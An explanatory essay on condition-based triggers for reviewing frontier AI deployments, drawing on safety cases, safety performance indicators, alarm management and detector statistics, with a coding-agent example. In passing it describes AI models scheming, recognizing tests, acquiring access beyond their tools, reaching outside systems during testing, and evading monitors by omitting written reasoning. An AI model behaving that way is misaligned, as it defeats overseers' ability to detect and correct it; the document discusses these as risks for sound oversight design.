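The reviews between stages are change-based triggers. They would prevent the long-task model from entering internal use based on tests meant for shorter work, if reviewers asked how long the runs would be. But another review would not necessarily follow if employees who already had access began giving the model week-long tasks instead of day-long ones. The wider monitoring could reveal such a shift, but OpenAI's post does not set a run length that would require another review.

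## How triggers for a frontier AI deployment could be written

A developer can take the limits for its triggers, such as a maximum task length, from its own argument that the system is safe. If the argument holds only for tasks of up to eight hours, a longer task is a reason to reassess it. Safety engineers already have methods for writing down such arguments and linking them to measurements, but frontier AI developers have only begun to use these methods.

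### The assumptions in a safety case

Engineers call a structured argument of this kind a safety case. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and they have since spread to the car industry, health care and high-rise building safety (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives (how safe the system has to be), arguments (why it is that safe), evidence for those arguments, and scope. The scope describes the system and the conditions under which the argument holds, including assumptions about how people will use it. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the case convinces them otherwise.

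Their example is an imaginary model that took 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Anyone with a free account can use it, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The case allows for a year of improvements to prompting and surrounding software, and for further training of up to about 10% of the original compute. Once the developer has used up this allowance, it must prepare a new case. The training allowance is generous, because 10% of 10²⁶ is 10²⁵ operations, which is the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk.

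These two limits depend on improvements to the system, but other sentences in the illustration could also become triggers. For example, the safeguard against misuse works only if staff read what the assistant flags, so a developer could measure the share of flags that staff read within a day and review the safeguard if that share falls below 90%.

METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers, uses a simpler arrangement. The developer lists conditions and, as soon as one fails, must run more intensive evaluations for hazardous abilities and adopt matching safeguards. The developer doesn't need to make an elaborate argument, but still has to explain why those conditions are the right ones.

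It is hard to write triggers from a safety case whose scope is vague. Google DeepMind published a case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, and could not tell whether the "AI model" in the argument included tools, long-term memory and surrounding software. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment", which the case covered, meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. If the model spread from one research group to the engineers who maintain Android, nobody could tell from the published text whether it had left the conditions the case assumed.

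Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers explain which observed behavior would invalidate their case. They had a particular reason to recommend this for DeepMind's argument, which relied on the model lacking certain abilities, such as awareness of its own situation. Some of those abilities also make a product more useful, so DeepMind was likely to be improving abilities that its argument required the model to lack.

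### Safety performance indicators

Makers of self-driving cars have a standard method for checking the claims in a safety case once a vehicle is on the road. It comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that the US standards organization UL first published in 2020. The standard asks for a safety case and recommends testing it against experience with safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false or at least in doubt.

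Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car keeps a safe distance from pedestrians. Its indicator might be the number of times per 10,000 kilometers that the car passes within a meter of someone, with a threshold of two. If the count reaches five, the claim has failed, even if the car has hit nobody. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who led the original draft of UL 4600, separates these indicators from ordinary performance figures because they can contradict a claim in the safety case. Average journey time may be useful to the company, but no value of it would contradict such a claim.

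An indicator has to measure something that happens often enough to count. In an illustration by Buhl and colleagues, a risk is unacceptable if it has at least a 1 in 10 million chance a year of causing an event with 1,000 deaths. No developer could check that threshold by waiting for such events, but a developer can check the supporting claims, such as whether staff read the flags or whether the agent stays within its permissions.

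An indicator supplies two of the six parts of a complete trigger, the observation and the bound. A threshold set as a rate, like the one for pedestrians, also partly serves as a significance test. The developer still has to decide who rules on a failed claim, how quickly, and what happens to the system in the meantime.

### How a dynamic safety case works

Cârlan and colleagues brought these indicators to general-purpose AI in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). Companies in other industries usually finish a safety case before deployment and update it by hand, which is slow and expensive. AI systems change too often for that, so Cârlan and colleagues propose software that does part of the work. In outline, it works like this:

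1. The developer writes the argument as a tree of claims that software can read, and links the claims to their evidence.
2. It attaches indicators with thresholds to the claims it can measure.
3. The software compares the tree with the current system and with new measurements.
4. If an indicator crosses its threshold, or a piece of evidence no longer describes the system, the software marks the affected claim and the claims that depend on it.
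5. People judge whether the claim has really failed. They then correct the argument, add a safeguard or restrict the system.

The developer of a coding agent might claim that the agent will not damage customers' live systems, based on two supporting claims: the agent can change only a copy of the code, and a programmer reads each change before it goes live. The developer can't watch people read, so its indicator is the share of long changes that users approve within ten seconds. If that share rises from 4% to 22%, the software marks the claim about reading for reassessment, and then the main claim. It does not mark the claim about the copy.

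The effect of a failed claim depends on how the argument combines its claims. The developer of this agent needs both of its claims to hold, because a copy protects nobody if users approve every change to the live system without checking it. DeepMind, by contrast, argued that a model could cause severe harm only if it was both very good at hiding its actions and aware of its situation, so showing that either condition was missing would be enough. If a new test found that the model had become aware of its situation, the conclusion could still hold, but it would depend entirely on the other claim. The developer should hear about this before that claim fails too.

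Marking only the affected claims also makes short deadlines more realistic. Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months for one round of review of a published case, with six people each working roughly a day a week for three months. A developer would need about four full-time people to do the same work in 30 days. Re-examining one claim about approvals might take a few days.

Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their method on a template for hacking abilities, not on a live product, and they stress that the first version of the argument still has to be right. Software can detect when a claim no longer matches its evidence, but not when the developer should have made a different claim.

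### Auditing when a system can do more

Some assumptions fail as soon as a system gains a new way to act. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey and colleagues use "affordances" to mean the resources and opportunities available to a system, such as a web browser, permission to send email, or access to a million users. They argue for auditing a system when its affordances change, because the same model can then have different effects on the world.

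They also distinguish between what a system can do with its current affordances and what it could do after using them to gain more. For example, an agent with a browser and a payment card could rent a server and run programs there, even though a server isn't on its list of tools. An auditor who checks only the list would miss this, and would do better to ask what else the agent could obtain with each new tool.

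For planned changes, this gives a clear time for the audit, before the developer turns on the new tool. It is harder to apply when affordances grow without a decision by the developer. For example, a customer may connect an agent to the company's payroll system through a general-purpose tool that the developer approved a year earlier. The list of tools stays the same, but the agent can now change salaries. To catch this, the developer has to describe each tool by what it lets the agent reach in each setting.

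### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safer training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they cover only reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, and not internal or external deployment. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

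Several of the measures resemble parts of a trigger. Developers should track how often models recognize that they are being tested and set "blocking thresholds" for that rate. This works like a safety performance indicator for the claim that test results predict a model's conduct. A monitor should watch runs live, alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it leads to harm, so that the interim action does not have to wait for anyone's judgment. Developers should also store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them, which would let investigators establish afterwards when a departure began.

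In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi lists the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as the people who would approve a run. He would add the board and members of the technical staff, to avoid leaving the decision to one level of management. The proposal also lets staff write dissents before a run starts, describing how it might go wrong. Those dissents could be a useful source of triggers, because a person who predicts a failure can usually describe its early signs.

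In November, OpenAI said that it relies on different protections at different stages. During training it is less sure of a model's alignment, so it depends more on isolation and gives the model no live internet access. After deployment it depends more on alignment and on controls built into the product. An internet connection would therefore break an assumption made during training, but a released product may not rely on that assumption. A developer needs a separate list of triggers for each stage, even for the same model.

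### Four triggers for a coding agent

Suppose the developer of the coding agent from the earlier examples has since tested it on tasks of up to eight hours. In those tests the agent worked alone, with a fixed set of twelve tools, for professional programmers. It edited a copy of the customer's code, and a programmer approved every change before it went live. The table gives a trigger for each of four conditions. All the values are invented, and a real developer would have to base its own on tests.

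| | Task length | Cooperating agents | New tools | New kinds of user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption in the safety case | The agent obeys the user's restrictions for the whole task | Only a person gives the agent instructions | The agent can change nothing outside the copy | The user can read code and would notice a harmful change |
| Observation | Time from first instruction to last action, counting restarts on the same task | Messages between agents, and files that more than one agent edits | What each session's tools can read, change or send | Monthly survey, plus the share of long changes that users approve within ten seconds |
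| Bound | 8 hours | 1 agent | The 12 tested tools, with the access they had in tests | Professional programmers |
| Significance test | The task exceeds 12 hours, or exceeds 8 and the agent can reach live systems | One agent can act on another's output without a person's approval | The tool can change, send, buy or delete anything outside the copy | More than 5% of surveyed users cannot read code, or quick approvals double |
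| Decision-maker | Safety reviewer outside the product team | The same reviewer, with a security engineer | Security engineer outside the product team | Safety reviewer, with a researcher who studies users |
| Deadline | Notify in 3 days, review in 30 | Notify in 1 day, review in 45 | Review before launch; if a customer adds the tool, notify in 1 day and review in 14 | Notify in 10 days, review in 60 |
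| Action | Stop tasks at 8 hours until longer tests are complete | Block messages between agents until group tests are complete | Make the tool read-only until tests are complete | Require a plain-language warning and a second approval for live changes |

"Notify" here means telling the decision-maker. A developer that follows the EU Code would also have to decide whether the departure requires an update to its Model Report.

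The bound on task length should not exceed the longest tested task. Suppose the developer ran 100 eight-hour tests and the agent never broke a restriction. An agent with a true failure rate of 3% per task would still have about a 5% chance of this result (0.97¹⁰⁰), so the tests can't rule out a rate of nearly 3%. If the risk is the same in every hour, a 24-hour task at that rate would fail about 8.7% of the time (1 − 0.97³). But the risk may well rise, since OpenAI found weaker memory for instructions on long runs, and eight-hour tests put no upper limit on the risk in the twentieth hour.

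The trigger for cooperating agents fires when one agent acts on another's output without a person in between, because a mistake or an unauthorized instruction can then spread. It does not fire when a customer runs ten agents on unrelated programs and the agents exchange nothing, which is a common and mostly harmless arrangement.

New tools need two deadlines because either the developer or a customer can add them. If the developer adds a tool, the trigger is change-based and the review can happen before the agent uses it. If a customer connects one, the agent may already be using it when the developer finds out. Making the tool read-only removes most of the danger while still letting the customer search and read. That would not be enough for a tool that exposes secrets, since the agent could still read them.

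The user trigger is the least reliable of the four. A quick approval may come from a beginner who can't read the code or from an expert who has seen the same change twenty times. The survey helps tell them apart, but people overstate their skills, and respondents may not be typical users. The developer should treat crossing the 5% limit as a reason to watch some sessions, with the users' consent, and not as proof that the product has reached the wrong people.

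Small departures can also combine. An agent might work for ten hours, two more than it was tested for, using a new tool that can only read web pages. Neither departure passes its significance test, but the agent would spend those two hours reading text from strangers, some of which may contain planted instructions. The developer could log each departure that it screens out and review any task that has two.

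The interim action should still allow the developer to carry out the review. In August 2026, OpenAI kept a significant number of research workloads paused until they met a stricter security standard, but it moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. If a restriction stops the tests that could justify lifting it, managers will soon look for a way around it.

After a successful review, the developer can raise the limit in writing to the new tested length. It can also agree on the tests beforehand, as makers of medical devices do in their change control plans. It should not raise the limit just because many ten-hour tasks have ended without complaints. NASA came to accept foam strikes on the space shuttle through similar reasoning, because earlier flights had returned safely despite them.

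### What developers can observe

Developers can measure most of these conditions in their own products. Anthropic's 2026 study of agents tracked how long Claude Code ran unattended and examined what customers used agents for on the company's public API, through which other companies build on its models. Software engineering made up nearly half of agents' tool use, with smaller shares in fields such as health care, finance and cybersecurity. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of tool calls, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

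Each of these figures could serve as an indicator. A safety case for a coding agent might assume that at least 70% of actions have a person involved, and the developer could check this every week. However, the figures are estimates, because Anthropic had Claude classify the actions from what it could see of each request. Claude could not see whether a person later checked the work in the customer's own software. Even at 0.8%, a service with 10 million tool calls a day would have 80,000 irreversible actions.

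On the API, an AI developer usually sees the name and description of each tool that a customer gives the model, but it does not see what the tool does on the customer's computers. A tool called "update_record" might edit a test file or a patient's prescription. Anthropic found that run length is also hard to measure on the API. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps no logs of their requests.

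Customers are better placed to make these observations. A developer could require large customers, by contract, to report the share of tasks longer than eight hours and any tool that can change live systems. It could supply software that counts these on the customer's systems and sends back only totals, to protect the customer's data. Customers would have some reason to underreport, because a review might restrict a service they rely on. The developer could reduce this incentive by offering to help test the setups of customers who are early to report a departure from the tested conditions.

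The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download, and can then observe almost none of its use directly. People run the model on their own computers, modify it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't pause the copies. Condition-based triggers tied to the developer's logs therefore don't work after release. Instead, the developer has to test the model before release with many tools, on long tasks, in groups of agents and with the safeguards removed. After release, it can study how people use and modify the model through public sources, such as code repositories and research papers. It can still use the findings to change its decision about the next model and to warn people running the current one.

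Even with full logs, the count of violations depends on how well the monitor detects them. The log records a run's length directly, but deciding whether an agent tried to get around a restriction takes judgment. OpenAI calls a model more "monitorable" if its reasoning and actions make misbehavior easier to detect, for instance because it writes down an intention to cheat. If a new version stops writing down such intentions, the monitor may detect fewer violations even though the model commits more.

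The developer should therefore give the monitor its own indicator. It could plant 100 known violations in test logs each month and require the monitor to find at least 95. If the monitor found only 80, the developer would stop relying on every claim that depends on the monitor. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI proposed something similar for the whole industry on November 30. The first limit on building more powerful systems would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior.

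### Is every use of a general model new?

A serious objection to all condition-based triggers for general-purpose AI is that people use these models for so many things that nearly every task is new in some respect. For example, a coding agent might work on a bakery's payroll program that nobody used in testing. If any task the testers did not try counts as leaving the evaluated conditions, the trigger will fire constantly and the developer will soon turn it off.

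The trigger should therefore concern the assumptions that the safety argument depends on, rather than novelty itself. The bakery's program is new, but the agent still works on a copy, for less than eight hours, for a programmer who reads the changes, so no assumption has failed. Now suppose a customer asks the agent to fix a spelling mistake on a website, a task it did hundreds of times in tests, but also gives it the password to the live database. The assumption that the agent can change nothing outside the copy is then false.

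This reply works only if the safety case explains why the system is safe. Feakins and colleagues find that many frontier AI cases do not explain this fully enough. They argue that frontier AI researchers borrowed the term "safety case" from engineering but left out much of the method. Engineers begin by identifying hazards, then reduce the risk of each through decisions about design, operation and maintenance, and keep the case up to date until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues argue that in many frontier AI cases, a model counts as safe to deploy because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of how engineers designed them, with tests as one step among many.

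If a developer argues only that nothing went wrong in 5,000 tests, there is no way to tell which features of those tests matter. Any difference could matter, including the bakery's payroll, so the objection about novelty is correct. A developer who argues instead that the agent can't damage live systems because it has no password for them knows to watch whether the agent gets one. Answering the objection therefore requires a safety case that identifies the conditions safety depends on, and many current safety cases may not do this.

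Feakins and colleagues may be somewhat too hard on tests, though they accept that many quantitative methods from engineering may not transfer to AI. Nobody can yet explain why a large model refuses a request in the way engineers can explain why a turbine blade holds, so for some claims a test is the best evidence available. A developer can still reduce how much its argument depends on such claims. The limits on a coding agent's access are ordinary software, which engineers understand, and an argument that depends on those limits is easier to monitor than one that depends on the model's good conduct.

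They also warn about "paper safety", where a company produces the case as a formality and then files it away. Live indicators partly address this because they expose false claims while the system is running. But a company can choose indicators that never cross their thresholds. An outside reviewer can test for this by asking when each indicator last came close to its threshold and running the indicators on records of past incidents to see whether any would have fired.

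### Hazards nobody listed

A trigger based on a safety case will miss any risk that the case leaves out. DeepMind's argument relied on the assumption that a misaligned model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues found two counterexamples in ordinary business software, neither of which involved concealment. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, an error in new code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. A developer that monitored only a model's stealth would get no warning if an AI agent made the same kind of mistake.

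The choice of what to monitor can have the same weakness, as it did when OpenAI misjudged where the danger lay. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the highest-risk work. The model that reached outside systems did so during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

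thezvi has the same worry about OpenAI's guidelines for training, which he calls "the enumeration pattern". A developer that works through a list of known risks may feel finished when it reaches the end. More reviewers help only up to a point. In the discussion of *Safety Cases Explained*, an introduction posted on the forum LessWrong, the author grants that even a well-resourced team with good incentives would probably miss some cases that nobody had ever thought of.

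No set of triggers can remove this problem, but some depend less on foresight than others. An assumption that a barrier holds covers every hazard that would have to pass through it. If the agent has no access to live systems, it cannot damage them directly, whether through stealth, error or a planted instruction, and the developer does not need to predict which. An alert for any new access to live systems would cover a failure like Knight Capital's as well as a scheming model.

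A developer can also count surprises. Reviewers could read a random sample of 500 tasks a month and mark any behavior that no claim or hazard in the safety case mentions, whether or not it did harm. If they usually find two a month and then find nine, the safety case describes the system less well than it did, even if the nine have nothing in common. This measure is crude and depends on reviewers being willing to record behavior that the review form has no category for. It will also miss rare events, since a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 tasks has a 0.5% chance of appearing in a sample of 500.

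Failed attempts also provide warnings. thezvi would count an incident from the moment a model intends or attempts something, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. This would include many more cases than counting only those that cause harm, and each would reveal an unexpected route before it succeeds. Intent is hard to establish, and the evidence for it depends on how much of its reasoning a model writes down, so a rule based on attempts is more practical.

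Whatever reviewers find in these ways should go back into the safety case as a new hazard, with its own claim and indicator. Feakins and colleagues recommend the hazard log, a tool from older industries in which an organization records each hazard it has to reduce. For residual risks, they also describe an owner who decides whether to accept the risk or spend more on reducing it. An entry for a failure like CrowdStrike's might include the risk of an agent sending a faulty update to every customer at once, the name of the engineer responsible, and a limit on how many customers any update may reach in its first hour.

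## How many alerts the triggers would raise

Each trigger a developer adds gives its reviewers more alerts, and people who receive too many start to miss the important ones. This happened at the Texaco oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, before an explosion on July 24, 1994. Operators faced a barrage of alarms for five hours beforehand, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page from the Health and Safety Executive, the UK's workplace safety regulator. By the usual account, two operators had 275 alarms to deal with in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds.

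One fault was a control valve that was shut although the control system showed it as open. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* concludes that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective, and that their screens did not give them the overview they needed. It also lists poor maintenance, a change to the plant that nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. Fewer alarms would have given the operators a better chance of finding the fault, though they might not have prevented the explosion.

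Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* recounts that the explosion led HSE to look at alarms more critically and to produce guidance. Too many alarms can also do damage long before an emergency, because people learn to disregard them. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) describes operators ignoring alarms before a 1998 explosion at an Australian gas plant, a habit much like the normalization of deviance at NASA.

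### Alarm limits in control rooms

The best-known limits on alarms come from EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's standard *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). The table follows the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from chemical engineers that combines the two.

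| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms still active after a long time, such as 24 hours | Fewer than 5 (ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Mix of priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | No figure |

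An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The target is to be in flood less than 1% of the time, which allows up to about seven hours a month.

The average of one alarm per ten minutes comes from an estimate of how long an operator needs to assess the problem, correct it and see the plant recover. This is the most useful part of the table for AI developers, because they can measure how long their own reviewers take. Reading the record of a six-hour agent run may take much longer than checking a pressure gauge, in which case the limit on alerts should be lower.

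Many plants have far exceeded these limits. The Energy Institute compares EEMUA's target of 144 alarms a day, or one every ten minutes, with daily averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. Peaks in those industries ranged from 180 to 350 alarms in ten minutes, against EEMUA's limit of 10. Emerson, which sells control systems, says that under the standards an operator can manage at most 12 alarms an hour over the long term, twice the target.

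A fixed limit can also distract from the purpose of an alarm system. In *From managing to optimizing alarms*, Slaugenhaupt argues that plants should aim for the right alarms in each situation, and that how many are too many depends on how urgent and complex the response is. He attributes the excess to modern software, which lets engineers add an alarm with almost no effort or money. Alarms on old control panels took enough of both to install that engineers needed a good reason for each one. AI developers are in the same position as engineers using modern software, since they can write a new check on an agent's logs in an afternoon.

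The limits in the table are also somewhat dated. They come from the third edition of EEMUA 191 and the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2. EEMUA has since published a fourth edition of its guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024), and the US standards body ANSI now lists the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 as historical. The IChemE Safety Centre designed its targets for large plants with central control rooms and advises other industries to adjust them.

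### A million sessions a day

Suppose customers of the coding agent run 1,000,000 sessions a day, and 10 of those sessions are in a significant unanalyzed condition. A detector checks every session, catching 95% of the significant ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. With these illustrative figures, it would raise about 10,000 false alerts a day and only 9 or 10 correct ones, so an accurate detector can still be nearly useless.

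The detector catches 9.5 of the 10 significant sessions on an average day. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990, which makes about 10,000 false alerts. In general, the share of alerts that are real is

*p* × *d* ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

where *p* is the share of sessions that are significant, *d* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of ordinary sessions it wrongly flags. The table applies the formula to three values of *f*. The last column shows how many reviewers would have to be on duty around the clock if each handled one alert every ten minutes.

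| Ordinary sessions wrongly flagged | False alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Reviewers on duty at all times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.5 | 0.1% | 70 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% | 7 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.5 | 8.7% | 1 |

Cutting the false-alert rate from 1% to 0.01% would remove 9,900 false alerts a day, while catching every significant session instead of 95% would add only half a real alert. For events this rare, a developer therefore gains much more from reducing false alerts, provided the detector doesn't miss more real cases as a result.

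Reviewers make mistakes too. HSE's *Control systems* assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about 1 time in 10, and at best 1 time in 100. At a failure rate of 1 in 10, reviewers would act correctly on 8.6 of the 9.5 real alerts. They would probably act correctly on fewer, because a desk where only one alert in a thousand is real is not a well-designed system.

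The developer also doesn't know how many sessions are significant. If there were 1,000 a day instead of 10, 8.7% of alerts from the first detector in the table would be correct, even though the detector hadn't improved. Finding out by random review is slow, because reviewers would have to read about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing even one of a kind that occurs 10 times in a million.

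### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

One kind of detector looks for requests unlike those in the tests. It might turn each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure the distance to the nearest test requests. Or it might use a language model to measure how improbable the text is. The developer chooses a threshold, and requests that score above it count as unfamiliar.

Researchers often rate such detectors, like the sepsis models, by their AUC, which here is the chance that an unfamiliar input scores higher than a familiar one. Even a detector with an AUC of 0.99 must wrongly flag 5% of familiar inputs to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones, if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. With a million familiar sessions a day, that is 50,000 false alerts a day. Under the same assumption, the 1% detector in the example needs an AUC of 0.9975, and the 0.01%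 detector needs 0.9999.

The false-alert rate at a stated catch rate, such as 95%, is a better figure for planning alert loads. Even this figure depends heavily on the test. A detector can easily tell poems from computer code, but requests about a test database are much harder to tell from requests about a live one, and that distinction matters more for safety.

Unfamiliar inputs are also a poor indicator of danger, since a new task such as the bakery's payroll program can be harmless. A detector that reads only the requests can't detect whether the agent has gained access to a live system. Such a detector is more useful for choosing which sessions people should sample than for deciding which ones are unsafe.

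A drift detector compares groups of inputs, such as this week's requests with last month's. It can pick up a change too small to see in any single request, and it raises at most one alert per comparison. But it can't identify which session is dangerous.

### Testing conditions instead of sessions

The developer can sharply reduce alerts by testing conditions instead of individual sessions. Suppose it tests 20 conditions weekly, such as the share of tasks over eight hours or the share with access to live systems. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alert, the developer gets about 10 false alerts a year (20 × 52 × 0.01). That is fewer than the roughly 25 notices a year that US nuclear plants send about unanalyzed conditions.

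The number falls further under a persistence rule, where the developer acts only when a condition fails its test in two consecutive weeks. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false alert in any given week falls to 0.01 × 0.01, and the total falls to about one false alert per decade.

Requiring two failed tests in a row delays the alert by a week if the departure is obvious and by longer if it is subtle. If a departure has only a 50% chance of failing the test each week, the first failure takes two weeks on average, but two in a row take six.

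The errors are often not independent, because whatever caused a false alert may still be there a week later. For example, a customer might change how its software records restarts, so that separate tasks look like one long task. If a false alert has a 50% chance of recurring the next week, the two-week rule produces about 5 false alerts a year, some of them repeats, instead of 0.1. Waiting a second week does little to rule out an error that lasts for months. Checking the condition against a second source, such as billing records, would help more.

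One error can also affect the measurements of several conditions. If a faulty update to the logging software distorts all 20 measurements, the developer may have no false alerts for almost two years and then 20 in the same week. The average is still about 10 a year, but the reviewers have to handle all 20 together. Waymo's remote staff had the same problem when many cars sent requests for help at once during the power cut.

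Rare events barely change weekly averages. Among 7 million sessions in a week, one session that runs for 100 hours instead of one raises the average length by about 0.05 seconds. If that session deletes a customer's database, the averages will look normal before and after. A persistence rule is no better, because it raises an alert only after the event happens again. The developer therefore needs a separate trigger for any single session that could do serious, irreversible harm, and can keep the number of those alerts down by limiting which sessions are able to do such harm.

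### Cumulative-sum charts

A weekly test considers each week separately, so it can overlook a small rise that continues for months. A cumulative-sum chart keeps a running total of small excesses. Each week the developer takes the new measurement, subtracts the normal value and a small allowance, and adds the result to the total. If the total would fall below zero, it goes back to zero. In symbols, the total in week *t* is

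*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *μ* − *k*)

where *x*ₜ is the measurement, *μ* the normal value and *k* the allowance. The chart raises an alert when *S*ₜ exceeds a limit, *h*.

Suppose 2.0% of the coding agent's tasks normally run longer than eight hours, and this weekly figure typically varies by 0.2 percentage points (one standard deviation). The developer sets the allowance at 0.1 points, or half a standard deviation, and the limit at 0.8 points, or four standard deviations.

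| Week | Tasks over eight hours | Change before any reset | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.9% | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 2.3% | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2.2% | +0.1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.4% | +0.3 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 2.2% | +0.1 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 2.3% | +0.2 | 0.9 (alert) |

No single week looks alarming, but five slightly high weeks in a row take the total past the limit.

Engineers compare charts by their average run length, the average number of weeks until an alert, which should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. With these settings, the average run length is about 336 weeks when nothing has changed, assuming the weekly figures are independent and follow a bell curve. One chart would give a false alert about every six and a half years, and 20 charts together would give about three a year. After a lasting rise of one standard deviation, from 2.0% to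 2.2%, the average run length falls to about 8 weeks.

A test that looks only at the latest week could have the same false-alert rate as the chart if its limit were 2.55%, which is 2.75 standard deviations above normal. It would take about 25 weeks on average to detect the same rise. But for a sudden jump of four standard deviations, this test would usually fire in the first week, while the chart would usually need two. A developer can run both if it accepts up to twice as many false alerts.

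It is safer to set the chart's "normal" value from the period that the safety evaluation covered and change it only after a review. If the developer recalculates it every month from recent data, a slow rise becomes part of the new normal and never triggers an alert. Errors that persist from week to week shorten the average run length, so the developer should test the settings on its own past data before relying on the calculated figures.

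### What each remedy can miss

Before reducing the number of real alerts, a developer should repair the faulty ones. The IChemE Safety Centre calls alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily "bad actors" and recommends starting with them, because a few often cause much of the load. In a student dissertation about one industrial site, Snelgar found that fixing the worst alarms could cut the alarm rate by 40%. Fixing alarms hides no real danger if they are faulty. But a 40% cut would still leave the coding agent's reviewers with 6,000 false alerts a day, so they would also need other remedies.

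| Remedy | How it reduces the load | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Significance test | Drops departures that seem too small to matter | Harm from an unexpected direction, or from several small departures together |
| Tiers of review | An automatic check clears most alerts before people see them | Cases that mislead both the detector and the check |
| Grouping | Combines alerts that seem to share a cause | A separate problem hidden in the group |
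| Persistence rule | Waits until the departure continues or recurs | A single, brief event |

A significance test works best when it uses information that the detector lacks. If only 3% of ordinary sessions can alter live systems, and false alerts are spread evenly, limiting alerts to those sessions reduces the false ones from 10,000 a day to 300. If nine in ten dangerous sessions can also alter live systems, the developer still catches 8.6 of the original 10. The dangerous sessions this limit excludes might include one where an agent can read secrets but can't change anything. HSE's principle is that every alarm should have a defined response, so if nobody can say what a reviewer should do about an alert, the developer should probably record the event without sending one.

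Adding a second tier of monitoring can reduce the load about as much. Suppose a second monitor examines each flagged session more closely, clears 98% of the false alerts and keeps 95% of the real ones. People then see 200 false alerts and 9 real ones a day, and at HSE's typical error rate they act correctly on 8.1 of the real ones. Each tier misses a few real cases, and the loss is greater if both monitors rely on the same clues, such as the agent's written reasoning, because an agent that leaves those clues out may get past both.

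The developer can't easily measure that loss by checking dismissed alerts. In this example, the second monitor dismisses about 9,800 false alerts a day and about one real alert every two days. Staff who reread a random 100 dismissed alerts each day would find a real one about once every seven months. They would learn much more by planting known violations and counting how many reach a human reviewer.

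Grouping suits events with one clear cause. Slaugenhaupt describes a failed compressor that sets off a dozen alarms on equipment that depends on its air. Once the operators know about the compressor, the system should suppress the follow-on alarms. He adds that suppression needs the right sensors and can be more complex than a safety system. At Milford Haven, suppressing alarms based on the faulty valve reading might have hidden the ones that contradicted it. For AI agents, a reviewer should see the size of each group and read a few sessions from it, including the one in which the agent had the most access.

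Persistence rules are good at removing alerts that switch on and off around a limit. Control rooms do this with short delays and with separate limits for starting and ending an alarm, much as an alarm flood is defined as starting at ten alarms and ending at five. The rules suit slow changes in how customers use a system but are the wrong choice for irreversible actions.

Operators can also silence an alarm temporarily, which ISA-18.2 calls shelving. An AI developer could similarly mute alerts about a customer whose unusual but harmless work keeps setting them off. The IChemE Safety Centre's definition of shelving includes a control, such as a time limit, that turns the alarm back on. Without one, a reviewer may forget to unmute the alerts and miss the customer's later departures from the tested conditions.

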